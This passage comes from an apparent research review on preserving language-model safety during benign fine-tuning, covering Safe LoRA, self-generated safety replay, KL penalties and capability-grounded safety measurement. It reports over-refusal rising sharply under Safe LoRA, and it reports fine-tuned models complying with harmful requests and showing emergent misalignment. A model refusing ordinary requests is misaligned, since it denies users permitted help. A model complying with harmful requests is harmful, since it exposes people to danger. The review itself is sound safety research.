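Safe LoRA, which corrects the weights after training and uses no safety data, showed a similar pattern on Llama. It lowered the attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. Part of the increase is a return to the aligned model's behaviour, since fine-tuning had made Llama more willing to answer all prompts. Developers who want fewer needless refusals would therefore lose some of the benefit of fine-tuning.

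### Replay with the model's own answers

Replay and output penalties are more closely related than they look. Suppose the stored replies are samples from the aligned model instead of refusals that people wrote. For a safety prompt x, the average replay loss over such replies is

average of −log π_θ(y | x) = KL(aligned‖new) + a constant

The expected cross-entropy loss on the aligned model's own answers equals the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the aligned one, plus the entropy of the aligned model's answers. That entropy doesn't depend on the fine-tuned model's weights θ, so training on these answers applies a KL penalty on their prompts, estimated from samples. If the answers make up a share r of the training data, the penalty strength relative to the task loss is λ = r/(1 − r), or 0.11 when r is 10%.

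In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) tested a method of this kind for developers who lack the original alignment data. They prompted each model to write safety-related requests and then answer them. A separate safety classifier flagged unsafe answers, which they replaced with safe ones. These requests and answers made up 10% of the fine-tuning data for five harmless tasks, two in maths and three in multiple-choice questions. The harmful score is the share of unsafe replies across four sets of requests. The averages below cover all five tasks.

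| Model | Harmful score: standard | Self-generated data | BeaverTails | Task accuracy: standard | Self-generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.95% | 0.50% | 14.01% | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.28% | 0.58% | 31.60% | 64.8% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.41% | 10.70% | 42.21% | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.54% | 13.68% | 43.42% | 60.6% | 57.4% |

Task accuracy barely changed except on Mistral, which lost nine points on a pronoun task and four on medical questions. Replaying BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, made three of the four models much more harmful, so replay with a badly chosen public dataset can be worse than no replay. Fang and colleagues attribute the increase in harm to unverified examples. This is plausible, since Alssum and colleagues used the dangerous part of BeaverTails as their harmful training data.

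Most of the improvement on Llama came from replacing unsafe answers with safe ones. Its harmful score was 6.28% after standard fine-tuning and 5.91% with the raw self-generated data, the version equivalent to a KL penalty. Removing the unsafe answers lowered the score to 4.99%, and replacing them lowered it to 0.58%. The aligned Llama model gave harmful replies to 10.5% of the requests in WildJailbreak, one of the four sets, so keeping the fine-tuned model close to it could give only a limited improvement. As with DER on Mistral, a penalty preserves faults in the original model that replay can correct.

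Replaying more safety data did not always make the model safer. When the share of safety data rose from 10% to 30%, Llama's harmful score on WildJailbreak after maths training rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues think the extra data blurred the model's boundaries. A simpler explanation is a shortage of corrected answers. They aimed for equal numbers of corrected and ordinary examples, but corrected ones made up less than 10% of the pool, so a larger share of safety data may have contained proportionally fewer of them. They did not measure over-refusal, which could well have increased.

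### Choosing the model by its task score first

A comparison can also go wrong if the fine-tuned models haven't learned the task properly. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose training settings by task accuracy, as a practitioner would, and then measure safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four tasks with checkable answers and on Alpaca. For each combination, they tried four LoRA settings and tested the model on 1,840 harmful requests from several benchmarks after each of five passes through the training data.

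Harmfulness generally rose over the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. The final models were usually the most accurate, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they were before fine-tuning. A study that stops after one pass could therefore report a loss of safety that longer training would reverse. The reason for the recovery is unknown.

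After training on multiple-choice science questions (ARC), some models answered requests for dangerous information with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 marked many of these replies unsafe, although they gave the user no dangerous information. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend catching such cases by measuring perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to another language model.

Different safety tests could lead to opposite conclusions. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B became safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, both of which are sets of harmful requests. For the smallest model, scores from a harmfulness judge and a compliance judge often moved in opposite directions during training.

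They then compared the most accurate ordinary LoRA model with the most accurate and the least harmful Safe LoRA models. Each cell gives task accuracy followed by the share of harmful replies.

| Model and task | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science with reasoning | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
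| Qwen3-4B, maths | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple-choice science | 86.9% / 48.7% | 85.9% / 5.8% | 84.8% / 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, science with reasoning | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

In the first row, reporting only one Safe LoRA model would be misleading. The most accurate one halved the harmful replies and lost less than a point of maths accuracy, while the least harmful one lost 18 more points of accuracy and reduced harmful replies by only another 0.7 points. Safe LoRA improved both safety and accuracy in maths on Qwen3-4B, but worsened both in science on Qwen3-8B. The large improvement in the fourth row is partly illusory, because many of the LoRA model's replies that were counted as harmful were incoherent.

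The last column also favors Safe LoRA because it shows the lowest of many harmfulness scores. A fairer comparison would also include the least harmful LoRA model.

These findings weaken some of Alssum and colleagues' results more than others. Their sentiment task trains the model to reply with a label, and they used the same judge, so some of the 6.2% ASR after standard training may come from meaningless replies. This is less likely for the maths and code tasks, which have long answers. Alssum and colleagues also trained with every method for exactly three passes over the data. With more training, a penalty that slows learning might have reached a better task score, and the standard run might have become safer.

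The rate of harmful replies after fine-tuning also differs between studies. In their maths runs, standard fine-tuning gave an attack success rate of 66.0%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on the same dataset and found between 7% and 11% harmful replies in their most accurate models. Developers of better-aligned models would have much less safety to gain from a penalty on maths data, and might still lose accuracy.

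### Larger models, other behaviour and fine-tuning services

Newer and larger models still lose some safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. Cao and colleagues found that nine fine-tunes of Qwen3-32B on general or coding instructions raised its compliance with harmful requests from 2.1% to between 13.2% and 21.9%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates only part of its network for each token, compliance rose from 0.7% to between 11.1% and 21.9%. Cao and colleagues did not test any penalties. The closest evidence at that size comes from Kaczér and colleagues, who applied a KL penalty to a 32-billion-parameter model, but they studied emergent misalignment from harmful data.

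Kaczér and colleagues also show how much the trade-off depends on which prompts the developer uses to measure the penalty. A KL penalty on the training examples held back learning. Another defence they tried was to add 5% ordinary requests, answered by the aligned model, to the training data, which amounts to a sampled KL penalty on unrelated prompts. With legal training data, this reduced broad misalignment from 25.3% to 1.3%, while the share of bad answers within the legal field was 22.5%, compared with 22.7% without the defence. With medical training data, it reduced broad misalignment from 19.8% to 4.9%, again with no loss of learning.

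The order changes on a third measure, the coherence of general replies. After legal training, 16.1% of this model's general replies were incoherent, compared with 2.3% under the KL penalty on the training examples and 22.7% with no defence. The choice of method therefore depends on how much a developer values each of the three outcomes.

Companies that sell fine-tuning hold the alignment data, so they can use DER, which needs modest extra storage. For 250 examples of 200 tokens each, with Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the stored logits take up about 3.2 GB at 2 bytes per number. Choosing λ is harder, since the company doesn't know what a customer's data will require. Kaczér and colleagues warn that a KL penalty applied by default could disappoint customers with unusual tasks. They and Alssum and colleagues both discuss what such companies could do, but neither group reports what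 any provider does.
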